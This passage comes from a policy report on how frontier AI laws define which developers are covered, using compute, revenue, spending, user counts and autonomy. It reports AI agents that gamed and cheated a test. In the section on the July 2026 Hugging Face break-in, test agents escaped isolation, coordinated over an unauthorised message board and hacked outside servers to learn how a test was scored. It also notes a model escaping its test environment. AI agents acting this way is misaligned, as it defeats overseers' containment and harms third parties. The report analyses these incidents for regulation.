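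Most of this supports placing duties on the whole company, but not choosing companies by their spending. A statute can require a developer to vet its staff and protect its methods once it has trained a single model above a compute threshold, and Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that as a possible intermediate step. Their comparison with banks also supports company-wide duties better than it supports a spending threshold. A bank's size is part of the danger because the failure of a large one hurts more depositors and lenders, whereas a stolen model can do the same damage whatever the size of the company that lost it.

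The California Report, published three weeks earlier, had advised against generic developer-level thresholds, citing DeepSeek as a small company with an influential model. It also warned that size tests could bring in huge companies from other industries that are only experimenting with AI, because total revenue includes income unrelated to AI. The sample clause addresses the second problem by counting only AI spending. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that it does not deal with small companies. They write that a law aimed at the largest developers may not be adequate if dangerous abilities spread to many firms behind the frontier, and that they have no very good answer to this.

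### The state laws

California's lawmakers added a revenue threshold to SB 53 late. In early July 2025, the bill covered anyone who had trained a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations, whatever the company's size. That month, *SB 53* (2025), a bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, proposed a revenue threshold of $100 million to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups. The same amendments introduced yearly independent audits, starting in 2030. The committee's second analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025), lists the concessions the bill's supporters had made to its opponents by September, including dropping the audits and raising the revenue threshold to $500 million.

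It would have made more sense to lower the threshold when the audit requirement was dropped. Publishing a safety plan costs less than also paying for an audit of it, so the lighter law could have covered smaller companies. The $500 million figure looks like the result of bargaining, and drafters elsewhere should not treat it as an estimate of which companies can afford the duties.

The enacted law has two tiers. A "frontier developer" has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, also had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) explain in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* that most of the requirements apply only to large frontier developers. Smaller frontier developers mainly have to publish basic facts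 about each new model and report serious incidents.

New York's original RAISE Act covered developers that had spent more than $5 million on computing for a single frontier model and more than $100 million in total, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The Future of Privacy Forum observed in 2025 that this spending test could cover a different group of companies from California's revenue test. The legislature later replaced the spending test with California's two thresholds, which are 10^26 operations and, for the main duties, $500 million in revenue. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state when they do academic research on AI, as well as Empire AI, a public research computing consortium. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027,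 according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also uses thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue. The law firm Latham & Watkins notes in *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* that several of the more onerous requirements apply only above the revenue threshold. These include the independent audit that California dropped, so the same revenue threshold now brings heavier duties in Illinois than in California.

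### The federal bill

The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, has three tiers and counts both revenue and AI spending. To enter a tier, a developer must meet every condition in that tier's row of the table.

| Tier | Training compute | Revenue, with affiliates | AI spending, with affiliates | Period for the money tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State laws, lower tier | Above 10^26 | None required | None required | – |
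| State laws, upper tier | Above 10^26 | Above $500 million | None required | Previous calendar year |
| Federal bill, "frontier developer" | Above 10^26 | None required | None required | – |
| Federal bill, "large" | Above 10^26 | Above $50 million | At least $1 billion | Previous 36 months |
| Federal bill, "very large" | Above 10^26 | Above $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Previous 36 months |

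The revenue condition for the federal middle tier is $50 million over three years. That averages less than $17 million a year, about a thirtieth of the states' annual threshold. Developers would recalculate both federal totals on the first day of every month.

### A laboratory with money but no customers

A hypothetical laboratory has trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. Over the past 36 months it has spent $2 billion on AI and earned $20 million in revenue. Under the state laws it falls in the lower tier because its revenue is far below $500 million. It also falls in the lowest tier under the federal bill, because although its spending is twice what the middle tier requires, its revenue is less than half the required $50 million.

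Other invented developers, all with a model above 10^26, show how the two approaches differ:

| Developer | AI spending, 36 months | Revenue, 36 months | Revenue, last calendar year | State laws | Federal bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory before its first real product | $2 billion | $20 million | $15 million | Lower | Lowest |
| The same laboratory after a small launch | $2.2 billion | $80 million | $65 million | Lower | Middle |
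| Retail chain that trained one large model | $300 million | $90 billion | $31 billion | Upper | Lowest |
| Fast-growing AI company | $12 billion | $4 billion | $3 billion | Upper | Middle |

The state laws place the retail chain above the laboratory, although the laboratory has spent nearly seven times as much on AI and is much more likely to produce a new dangerous ability. The federal bill puts both in the lowest tier, which seems right for the retail chain but not for the laboratory.

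Among developers that have spent $1 billion on AI, the $50 million revenue condition exempts only those with few paying customers. It is hard to defend as protection for companies that could not afford the duties, because at $5 million a year the duties would cost the laboratory less than 1% of its average yearly AI spending. The Office of Rep. Trahan describes the upper tiers as "keyed to AI-related development expenditures" and gives no reason for the revenue condition. If the aim is to spare non-commercial research, New York's exemption for universities does that more precisely.

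Revenue reflects part of the risk. When a model has more paying customers, more people can misuse it and more businesses depend on it working. But a thief can copy a model before the developer has sold anything, and a model can evade its developer's control during testing. Spending is the better proxy for those dangers because it pays for the chips, researchers and experiments that produce new abilities. That includes spending on teacher models and discarded runs, which a compute count for a single model may leave out.

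Even a spending test can give different results depending on the period it measures. If the laboratory spreads its $2 billion evenly over three years, it spends about $667 million a year and never reaches the $1 billion threshold in Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample clause. If it spends $300 million, then $600 million, then $1.1 billion, the clause covers it from the start of the third year, because planned spending counts. A drafter could include both a three-year total, which suits a developer that spends steadily, and a forward-looking yearly figure, which suits one that is growing fast.

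### Two real developers

Safe Superintelligence closely resembles the invented laboratory. Ilya Sutskever, previously OpenAI's chief scientist, founded it with two colleagues in June 2024 and said it would not sell products before building superintelligence. By April 2025 it had reportedly raised about $3 billion and released nothing. The company had not disclosed its training compute, but at the prices given earlier, that sum would pay for more than 20 training runs of 10^26 operations. Even if it had completed one such run, it would have been in the lowest tier of the state laws and the federal bill, because money from investors is not revenue.

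Interest on a developer's cash deposits might count as revenue, because the New York, Illinois and federal texts do not define "gross revenues". A company that keeps $2 billion on deposit at 4% earns $80 million a year, enough to pass the federal $50 million condition in about eight months. Accountants normally report interest separately from sales, so the company would have a good argument that the interest does not count, but a definition in the statute would settle the question.

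Singer and Phillips-Robins point out that DeepSeek, which lets anyone download its models, was still below SB 53's compute threshold in October 2025. Yet an American government testing centre had found DeepSeek's latest models far easier to hijack or to trick into ignoring their safeguards than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. California's revenue test could not have corrected this, because a company test applied on top of a compute threshold can only remove developers from a tier, not add those the threshold missed.

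Suppose DeepSeek trains a model using more than 10^26 operations. Crowell & Moring reads the state laws as covering any developer whose models people in those states can use, so DeepSeek would probably be a frontier developer. Whether it was a large frontier developer would depend on the revenue of DeepSeek, a private company in Hangzhou, and its affiliates, which would probably include High-Flyer, the hedge fund that financed it. Outsiders can often estimate an open-weight model's training compute with the parameter formula, but they have no comparable way to estimate a private company's revenue.

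Revenue is also a poor test for open-weight developers in general. Giving a model away brings in little money, but it is the only kind of release a developer cannot take back. Meta, which has also released open-weight models, exceeds every revenue threshold because it sells advertising. Two companies could therefore release equally dangerous models in the same way and owe different duties because one of them earns revenue from another business.

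### How a developer could stay below the line

#### Splitting the company

A developer might put its model in one company and its sales in another, so all four texts add affiliates' money together. The New York and Illinois laws define an affiliate as a person that controls another, is controlled by it or shares a controller with it, "directly or indirectly", but the U.S. House of Representatives bill refers only to control "through an intermediary". Read literally, the bill leaves out a subsidiary that its parent owns directly, which is the most common arrangement. A court might well read the clause more sensibly, but copying the state wording would remove the doubt.

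None of this covers an investor that pays for most of a laboratory's work without controlling it. American banking law treats ownership of 25% of a company's voting shares as control, and an AI statute could use the same threshold. New York and Illinois both define a "person" to include a group of persons acting in concert. A regulator could apply that definition to two companies that have separate owners but work as one developer.

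Selling the model is harder to deal with because the texts define a frontier developer as someone who has trained a frontier model or started to. On a literal reading, a new company that only buys the finished parameters has none of a frontier developer's duties, while the seller no longer controls the model. The definition should also cover anyone who acquires a frontier model's parameters with the right to alter and release it.

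Ball and Ramakrishnan expect evasion through corporate structure to fail because courts can already look past it, for example by treating several companies as one employer in labour cases or merging their assets in a bankruptcy. They also argue that a bad-faith attempt would be obvious because there are so few companies at the frontier. This second argument is convincing for a well-known company that suddenly splits in two, but less so for a laboratory whose founders chose a convenient structure at the start.

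#### Moving revenue

The states use revenue from the previous calendar year, which creates a delay even if nobody cheats. Suppose a laboratory that has already spent $1 billion on AI launches its first product on 1 January and earns $50 million in revenue a month. Its revenue for the year is $600 million, and it becomes a large frontier developer under state law the following January. Under the federal bill it would enter the middle tier on 1 March, ten months sooner.

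Measuring revenue by calendar year also lets a company near the threshold stay under it with small adjustments. A company on course for $510 million could delay a $15 million contract until January, or take payment in shares of a customer's business and argue about their value. Under a 36-month total checked monthly, delaying a payment by a few weeks would delay the company's entry into the tier by only a few weeks. The disadvantage is that old revenue keeps a shrinking company in the tier for up to three years.

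#### Relabelling spending

The federal bill counts money "attributable to" AI development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security or evaluation. This includes both running costs and long-term investments, so a developer can't stay below the threshold by buying chips instead of renting them. The word "attributable" is the weak point, because developers use the same chips to train models and to serve customers, and serving customers is not on the list. If a company spends $1.4 billion on chips over three years, has no other AI costs, and attributes 65% of the spending to development, its total is $910 million and it stays out of the middle tier. If it attributes 75%, its total is $1.05 billion and it falls into that tier.

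*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that a developer could leave out substantial parts of its work if the rules count only the final training run or exclude discarded branches. It recommends counting the cost of preparing data and of teacher models used for distillation, but not openly available resources. The federal definition is broad enough to include most of these costs. A regulator would still need a fixed method for dividing the cost of shared chips, such as by recorded hours of use, and a rule that counts computing at its market price when an investor supplies it in exchange for shares.

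Counting security and evaluation costs has the odd effect of moving a developer closer to the upper tiers when it spends more on protecting and testing its models. Those costs are probably too small a share of the total to deter developers from that work. Excluding them would create a bigger problem, because a developer could describe much of the grading done in reinforcement learning as evaluation.

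### What firms do at other size thresholds

Economists have measured how companies respond to similar thresholds in other fields. Many French labour laws apply once a firm has 50 employees. Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen studied French firms from 1995 to 2007 in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2016) and found unusually many with just under 50 employees and unusually few with just over. They estimated that the laws cost firms about as much as a 2.3% tax on labour.

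American banks face extra rules at $10 billion in assets, including supervision by the federal consumer finance bureau and a cap on the fees they earn from debit cards. *Differential Bank Behaviors around the Dodd-Frank Act Size Thresholds* (Bouwman, Hu and Johnson, 2018) found that banks close to the threshold slowed their growth after Congress created it in 2010. Banks are large, audited and used to supervision, so their behavior is better evidence than the French case that sophisticated companies also respond to thresholds.

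The duties in the invented example would cost a company at the $500 million threshold 1% of its revenue, which is close to the burden on the French firms. But staying below the threshold can cost an AI company much more. A French firm with 49 workers can avoid the rules by not hiring one more person, while an AI company whose revenue is about to rise from $400 million to $1.2 billion would have to give up $700 million in sales to save $5 million. It is unlikely to hold back its growth for that, but it might delay an invoice or reclassify an expense, since doing so costs almost nothing. The bank evidence applies best to developers that grow slowly or would face much heavier duties in the next tier.

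The French pattern is visible because thousands of firms are near the threshold. At most a few dozen frontier developers would be near any threshold, so a regulator could not tell from the numbers alone whether companies were avoiding the law. It would have to examine the accounts of each developer that reported revenue or spending slightly below the threshold.

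## Using the scale of deployment

Revenue is only a rough guide to how many people use an AI system, since a free chatbot can have 100 million users and little income. Some laws therefore count users directly, which companies already do. The number of users, or "reach", correlates closely with some kinds of harm, but few of those harms are the catastrophes that the top tier is meant to prevent.

### What a user count measures

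A user count mainly measures exposure. Suppose a faulty update makes a chatbot give dangerous medical advice once in every million conversations. That happens about once every three weeks at 50,000 conversations a day, but 100 times a day at 100 million.

Reach is a weaker measure of dependence. When a model stops working, every business that relies on it is in trouble at once, but some can cope much better than others. A simple count gives ten thousand online shops that use a model to write product descriptions fifty times as much weight as two hundred ambulance services that use it to sort emergency calls. Yet the shops could wait a day or change supplier, while the ambulance services could not.

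More users also means more chances for misuse, but a service that grows from 1 million users to 100 million probably gains far fewer than a hundred times as many serious attackers. Someone planning a biological attack will look for the model that helps most, and may lie to get access to it, so attackers aren't a random sample of the public. If they were, and one user in 10 million attempted an attack each year, a service with 100 million users would average ten attempts a year, and one with 100,000 users would average one a century.

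| Harm | Users needed | How closely a user count follows it |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous medical advice after a faulty update | Many, for widespread harm | Closely |
| An outage that stops customers' work | Many, for widespread harm | Roughly, because some customers can switch easily |
| Coaching someone through making a pathogen | One | Poorly |
| Theft of the model's parameters | None | Not at all |
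| A model evading control during testing | None | Not at all |

Bad advice and outages normally involve no weapon, serious crime or evasion of control, so they fall outside the legal definition of catastrophic risk even if they injure more than 50 people. This is a good reason to give widely used services some duties of their own, but not to decide who belongs in the top tier by counting users.

### Reach in European and Chinese rules

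#### The AI Act's 10,000 business users

Annex XIII of the EU AI Act lists seven criteria that the European Commission must consider before it designates a model below the compute threshold as posing systemic risk. Five describe the model itself, such as its size, training data and test results. The other two are the number of registered end-users and whether the model's reach gives it a high impact on the EU's internal market. The law presumes a high impact once at least 10,000 registered businesses based in the EU have access to the model, but the annex gives no figure for end-users.

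Making a model available to 10,000 businesses creates a presumption on one criterion, but the Commission must still consider the others before deciding whether the model belongs in the upper tier. This discretion is useful because the threshold is low. The EU has more than 30 million businesses, so 10,000 is about one in 3,000. A sole trader counts as much as a carmaker, and businesses with access count even if they never use the model. A modest model that writes advertisements for 12,000 small shops would meet the threshold, while one licensed to 30 pharmaceutical companies would fall far short.

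It is unclear whether reach alone could justify a designation. Annex XIII refers to "capabilities or an impact" equivalent to those of the most advanced models, which suggests that it could. But the EU AI Act defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, so the provider of a popular but weak model could argue that the model poses no such risk. A drafter who wants reach to be enough should say so in the definition of systemic risk.

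#### The Digital Services Act's 45 million users

The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms and search engines, relies on reach much more directly. Its strictest duties apply to services with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about 10% of the population. According to the European Commission's *On the application of Article 33 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2025), the Commission must adjust the figure if the population changes by at least 5% from its 2020 level. By October 2025 the population had grown by 2.7 million, or about 0.6%. This threshold therefore needs far less updating than a compute threshold.

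On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act. Its *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that can answer questions and search the web. The search function was decisive because the Act covers search engines and platforms that spread other people's content to the public. A chatbot that neither searched the web nor spread such content could have 200 million users and still fall outside the Act.

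OpenAI reports 159.1 million monthly users in the EU. *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) notes that this figure covers only people who use search, a fraction of ChatGPT's European users. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the ordinary chat function may count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess, but the Commission has not settled the question.

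OpenAI will have to assess and reduce risks to children, mental well-being, elections and public security, among others. Most of these risks grow with the size of the audience. The European Commission's list of designated services shows that ChatGPT has close to as many users as Wikipedia, which has 151.1 million. Similar audience sizes are a sensible reason for similar duties when the concern is false information about an election, but are irrelevant when it is help with a cyberattack.

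The procedure is also slow by the standards of AI development. ChatGPT's search function already had about 120 million EU users in October 2025, when Euronews (2025) reported that the Commission had begun an assessment. The Commission designated the service ten months later, and the extra duties apply from January 2027, about fifteen months after OpenAI published the user figure. The Commission cites the shopping platform Temu, which it designated thirteen months after the platform's European launch, as an example of fast designation. By comparison, Anthropic assessed three successive versions of Mythos between June and November 2026.

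The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) uses reach more modestly, to decide who supervises a system. It makes the Commission the supervisor under the AI Act for AI systems that are, or are part of, a very large platform or search engine. This is a good use of a user count, since one authority can supervise a service used across the EU more consistently than 27 national ones could.

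#### China's combined grading

China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, published in September 2025, is non-binding guidance. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, reports in *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* that the framework sorts AI risks into five levels, taking into account where and how widely people use a system and how intelligent it is.

Combining these factors could avoid the main weakness of a user count, depending on the method. If the worst score sets the grade, a very capable model with no users can still receive the highest grade, whereas averaging the scores would lower its grade because it has no users. A drafter applying this approach to catastrophic risk should therefore use the worst score.

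### A break-in by a model with no customers

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to share models and data. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes the incident mainly to a research model that OpenAI used only internally and did not intend to release. The agents were taking a hacking test and should have had no internet access. They got online anyway, ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. They also broke into part of OpenAI's own research network.

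OpenAI let outside researchers from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examine the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had used an unauthorised message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. Many had received impossible tasks. The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored, so that they could pass it by cheating.

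These figures are approximate. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, looked mostly at events between 7 and 13 July, and analysed about 1,300 long transcripts with the help of AI agents that were often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove confidential material from their report. But OpenAI itself says that the main model was internal, so the most important fact for a user count does not depend on the investigators' analysis. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, estimates that the other model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for only about 5% of the activity.

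The research model had no customers during the attack, so a trigger based on customer numbers would not have applied to it. No human directed the attack, so the agents' autonomy mattered rather than how many people used them. OpenAI had also given the models weaker safeguards than its public products have, to find out what they could do. Duties that begin at release would therefore have missed the period when this model's safeguards were weakest.

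One version of a reach trigger would have covered the model. ChatGPT's search function had passed 45 million EU users long before July, and a law could have placed duties on everything OpenAI did on that basis, including its internal research. The Digital Services Act does not go that far, because its duties apply to a service and its related systems. Even a company-wide trigger would not cover a laboratory with no products, such as Safe Superintelligence, if it ran the same test.

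The damage was far smaller than the disasters in the statutory definitions, but similar incidents have occurred. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the day before OpenAI disclosed its role, it described a separate case in which an unreleased model escaped its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents of agents misbehaving across all the major AI companies.

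### Internal use and open weights

Developers can use a model in their own research and programming for months before they sell it, and may never sell it. SpringLex's *Annex XIII Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models* reproduces the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. The Commission partly makes up for this by requiring companies that plan to release a model to give notice during training. A company that plans to use its model only internally has a good argument that it need not give notice, however heavily it uses the model.

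Counting people is also the wrong way to measure internal use. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in a test that had no outside customers. A regulator could ask developers to report how many copies of a model they run, or how much computing power the copies use, and either figure would reveal activity on that scale. Neither would make a good threshold for the top tier, because about 700 agents took part in the attack, and an ordinary company might run that many to process insurance claims.

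The developer of an open-weight model cannot count its users, because people run the model on their own machines and do not need an account. Download figures are a poor substitute because one download can supply an app with a million users, while an automated system may download the same file a thousand times. During the July break-in, Hugging Face used a Chinese model on its own servers to defend itself, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (2026). The model's developer would have had no direct way to see that use, or an attacker's use of the same model.

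The AI Act's presumption based on registered business users fits open-weight models badly, because any business in the EU can use one without registering. The Commission can still designate such a model on other grounds. Any duty triggered by evidence of wide use would come too late anyway, since the developer cannot recall the copies.

### How a company could keep its count low

#### Choosing whom to count

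Most of the figures on the Commission's list come from the companies, and how users are counted can determine whether a service passes the threshold. LinkedIn reports 45.2 million logged-in users, barely above the threshold, and 132.5 million visits from people who had not logged in. The clothing retailer Zalando reports 74.5 million users for its retail business but 26.8 million for content from other sellers. Zalando challenged its designation, but the EU's General Court upheld the designation in September 2025.

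A statute should define "user" and let the regulator count everyone when a company cannot separate one group from another. The Digital Services Act allows the Commission to set a counting method, as legalblog.ie's *Large Platforms & Engines* explains, but a new AI law should settle the method before the first reports are due.

Averages also hide rapid growth. The Digital Services Act uses the average number of monthly users over the past six months. If a new chatbot gains 12 million users a month from launch, it has 72 million in the sixth month but an average of only 42 million, which is below the threshold. A rule for AI could use the latest month as well as the average.

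#### Splitting a service across brands

The Digital Services Act counts each service separately, and Google has five on the Act's list of very large services. Splitting a social network with 80 million users in half would badly damage it, because people join to reach one another. A chatbot's users would lose almost nothing from a split, since its answers don't depend on how many other people use it. A company could therefore offer one model under two names, with 40 million users each, and keep both below the Act's threshold of 45 million. To prevent this, the law should add together the users of all services that run on the same model, including those of affiliates.

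#### Selling through other companies

Suppose a developer sells access to 50 companies, and each builds an app with 2 million users. Up to 100 million people use the model, but the developer has only 50 business customers, far below the threshold of 10,000 in Annex XIII. Many developers sell this way for ordinary commercial reasons, so a clause against deliberate evasion would not cover them.

The law could require each reseller to tell the developer how many people used its app each month, without naming them. The sum of these counts would be too high, because some people use several apps. The regulator could treat the sum as the true figure unless the developer shows how much the apps' users overlap.

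#### Releasing in stages

Developers often release a model to a small group first, which lets them find faults while few people are exposed. A law should not discourage this. For harms that grow with the number of users, it makes sense to apply the safety duties only when the release widens.

For other harms, waiting until a model is widely used can impose duties in the wrong order. If a law counted the users of Anthropic's Fable and Mythos separately, it could put Fable, the heavily guarded public version, in the top tier and leave out Mythos, which only approved organisations can use. A developer could also stay below the threshold by keeping a waiting list indefinitely and calling the product a trial.

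### Duties that fit a user count

A large user base is a good reason to require a company to look for incidents among its users and report them. In the medical example, the larger service would produce 100 dangerous answers a day, enough for staff to spot a pattern quickly. Staff at the smaller one might need months to see the same fault more than a few times. Detailed reporting also costs money, and a service with 100 million users can usually spread the cost more easily.

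Developers should have to report serious internal incidents regardless of how many people use their products, because a rule limited to popular products would not have required OpenAI to report the July break-in. According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the worst, ideally with independent researchers. These duties should cover every frontier developer, including those with no customers.

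Scale of deployment is also a good basis for duties to keep a service running. The law could require a company whose model supports thousands of businesses to give notice before withdrawing it, plan for outages and help customers move their data. The regulator should also consider how easily customers can switch, so that the ambulance services in the earlier example get more protection than the shops. The law must let the developer shut down a dangerous model immediately, even if millions rely on it. Requiring the developer to keep an older, safer model ready would make a shutdown less disruptive.

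The number of users cannot determine which models need testing before release, because it is zero until then. New features in already popular services are a partial exception, since the company knows the likely audience in advance. The Digital Services Act requires very large services to assess risks before they introduce functions likely to have a critical impact. This approach works for checking how a new version of ChatGPT might affect children, but it does not cover a new company's first model or a model kept inside the laboratory.

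Security for a model's parameters should not depend on reach either, since a thief can copy them before the model has any users.

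## Using the degree of autonomy

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face chose their own steps, with no human directing them. An AI agent is a system that takes actions, such as running code or sending messages, as well as producing text. Its autonomy usually means how much it does without a person deciding. Several published schemes grade agents by autonomy, and a rule-maker might want to grade frontier models the same way.

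*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats autonomy as a design decision separate from capability, which is how well a system does a task, and from generality, which is how many kinds of task it can do. An agent that must consult its user before every action has little autonomy, however capable it is. A program that can only call a calculator has a lot of autonomy if it runs all day without supervision.

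A statute that borrows this definition should replace "user" with "person". The definition measures autonomy by how far an agent works without its "user", which can be another AI system. An agent that asks a second agent for permission would therefore score low on autonomy even if no human saw the request.

### Five levels by the user's role

Feng and colleagues illustrate their scale with the same agent, tools and request throughout, changing only the user's role. The request is for help understanding how generative AI has affected the American economy since 2022.

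| Level | User's role | What the agent does | What the user does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Suggests search terms and summarises reports on request | Plans the work and makes the decisions |
| 2 | Collaborator | Drafts a plan and does part of the work | Edits the plan, does the rest and can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Leads the research and asks for the user's views | Gives feedback and can pause the agent, but cannot take over |
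| 4 | Approver | Does the work, stopping only when it is stuck or needs permission | Supplies passwords and approves or rejects important steps |
| 5 | Observer | Produces the whole report alone | Reads the activity log and can switch the agent off |

Feng and colleagues think the risks of level 5 may outweigh the benefits in most cases. One exception they allow is an agent in a closed environment, where its actions cannot affect the outside world. The July break-in showed that this exception depends on how secure the environment is.

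The best-known scale of this kind is SAE J3016, which grades driving automation from 0 to 5. At level 2, the car steers and brakes, but the driver must watch the road. At level 3, the car drives itself in certain conditions, and the driver must take over when alerted. A level 4 car needs no driver within set limits, such as one district in good weather, and a level 5 car has no such limits. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for grading agents that companies build for their own use, cites J3016 as proof that such levels can serve as a basis for regulation.

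The driving scale works well in law because it describes a single activity with familiar dangers. But a level 4 AI agent might be booking restaurant tables or reconfiguring a power station. A regulator can learn from the level how often a person decides, but not what happens if the decision is wrong.

Scales of autonomy also differ. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) includes one that runs from a system that does a single automated task to one that does every task without oversight, so it measures generality and autonomy together. A thermostat would be at the bottom of that scale and near the top of Feng's. On another scale, by Morris and colleagues, the AI is a "consultant" at level 2, whereas on Feng's the user is the consultant, at level 3. A law that refers to "level 3 autonomy" therefore needs to specify which scale it means.

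### Thermostats and trading software

If high autonomy were enough to put a system in the top tier, the tier would include thermostats, lifts and the invoice router from the start of this report. A thermostat, for example, switches a boiler on and off all winter without anyone's approval.

Autonomous software can do serious damage without being intelligent. On 1 August 2012, the American stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. According to a 2013 order from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), Knight had installed new code for sending customers' orders to the stock exchanges, but a technician missed one of its eight servers. The new code reused a switch that had once activated an old function, and on the eighth server the switch still did. The old function no longer detected when an order had been filled, so it kept trading. The system made more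 than 4 million trades while handling 212 customer orders.

People were present throughout, but Knight's staff made the losses worse when they tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked. No one could have approved the trades one by one, because they came at about 1,500 a second. An automatic limit on Knight's total position would have stopped the trades. The SEC already had a rule requiring brokers to keep controls of that kind, and it fined Knight $12 million for breaking it. The rule applies however simple or sophisticated the trading software is, so Knight's failure is no reason to put order-routing software under a frontier AI law.

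The next table separates autonomy from the other properties that matter.

| System | Acts without a person deciding | Range of tasks | What it can affect directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes | One | A boiler |
| Knight's trading software | Yes | One | The stock market and Knight's money |
| General chatbot without tools | No | Very wide | Nothing |
| General agent with code, internet access and passwords | Yes | Very wide | Any system it can reach |

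The agent in the last row is the worrying one. Engineers can list most of the ways a narrow program might fail and set a limit for each, but a general agent that meets an obstacle may get around it in a way nobody listed, such as by exploiting an unknown flaw in someone else's software.

Autonomy should not be a condition for entering the top tier, because a chatbot can coach someone through making a pathogen while the person decides every step and the chatbot takes no action of its own. A law that covered only autonomous systems would exclude such a chatbot.

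### One model, many products

Autonomy is a property of a model's deployment rather than of the model itself. An insurer can use a frontier model to draft letters that a clerk checks and signs, or let the same model settle claims overnight with nobody on duty. The insurer can switch between these uses in an afternoon.

Ansari distinguishes four roles at this stage: the developer, the deployer, the end user, and whoever fine-tunes the model or builds its "scaffold". The scaffold is the software that gives the model tools and memory and lets it work through many steps. Any of these parties may be able to remove an approval step, so a developer cannot know before training how autonomous its model will be. If the tier were based on autonomy, a customer could move a model into it by changing a setting.

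Supervision duties belong with whoever controls the setting. The insurer should decide which payments need a person's approval, keep a log of the agent's actions and be able to stop it. The developer controls some things the insurer does not, such as whether its product lets customers switch off approval for dangerous actions. Sometimes one company has both roles, as OpenAI did when it ran its own agents in July.

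Developers should run safety tests on the assumption that nobody will supervise the model. Anyone who steals the parameters, or downloads them from an open-weight release, can build a scaffold that lets the model act without human approval. Ansari finds that fine-tuning can remove controls inside a model, while controls that a platform runs outside it can survive. But those outside controls only help when the model runs on that platform.

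#### Certificates of autonomy

Feng and colleagues propose that an independent body issue "autonomy certificates". A developer would submit its agent with evidence that it stays at or below a certain level of autonomy, and the body would run its own tests. The certificate would apply only to that combination of model, tools and environment, so the developer would have to renew it after adding, for example, a tool that can edit a database.

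Such a certificate might help a hospital choose an agent, but it would be a poor trigger for the top tier because, as Feng and colleagues themselves point out, agents at different levels can pose similar risks in practice. For example, an agent that can earn money entirely alone is at level 5, while one that can do so only after its user clicks a button to approve is at level 4.

Another problem is that their proposed test partly measures capability, which the scale was meant to leave out. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone, and if it does well enough, it counts as level 5. Otherwise a user gives it more and more help until it passes, and the amount of help sets the level. A strong agent could therefore score 5 even if the product built around it asks permission at every step, so a certifying body would also have to inspect how the product works in use.

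### The length of task a model can finish

A drafter who wants a trigger that attaches to the model could ask how long a task it can finish unaided. METR publishes the best-known measure, called the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays skilled professionals to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then has an AI agent try each task six times and fits a curve to the results. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. The curve has this form:

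chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

Here, t is the time a human expert needs, h is the model's time horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Under this curve, with b set to 1 as an illustration, a model with a horizon of 8 hours has an 80% chance of succeeding at a two-hour task. Its chance reaches 99% only for tasks under five minutes long.

METR's horizon measures a model's capability by the difficulty of the tasks it can do, with difficulty judged by how long a task takes a human. The name misleads people, because a horizon of 8 hours does not mean that the model can work alone for 8 hours. AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than humans. The horizon shows what a model might get done if left unsupervised. It separates frontier models from ordinary automation much better than autonomy does, because Knight's trading software and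 the thermostat can't do any of METR's tasks.

#### How precise the figures are

In January 2026, one of the measure's developers described its limits in a METR note (2026). On that measure, METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% range from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. If a statute had set a threshold of 8 hours, nobody could have said with confidence whether the model was above or below it.

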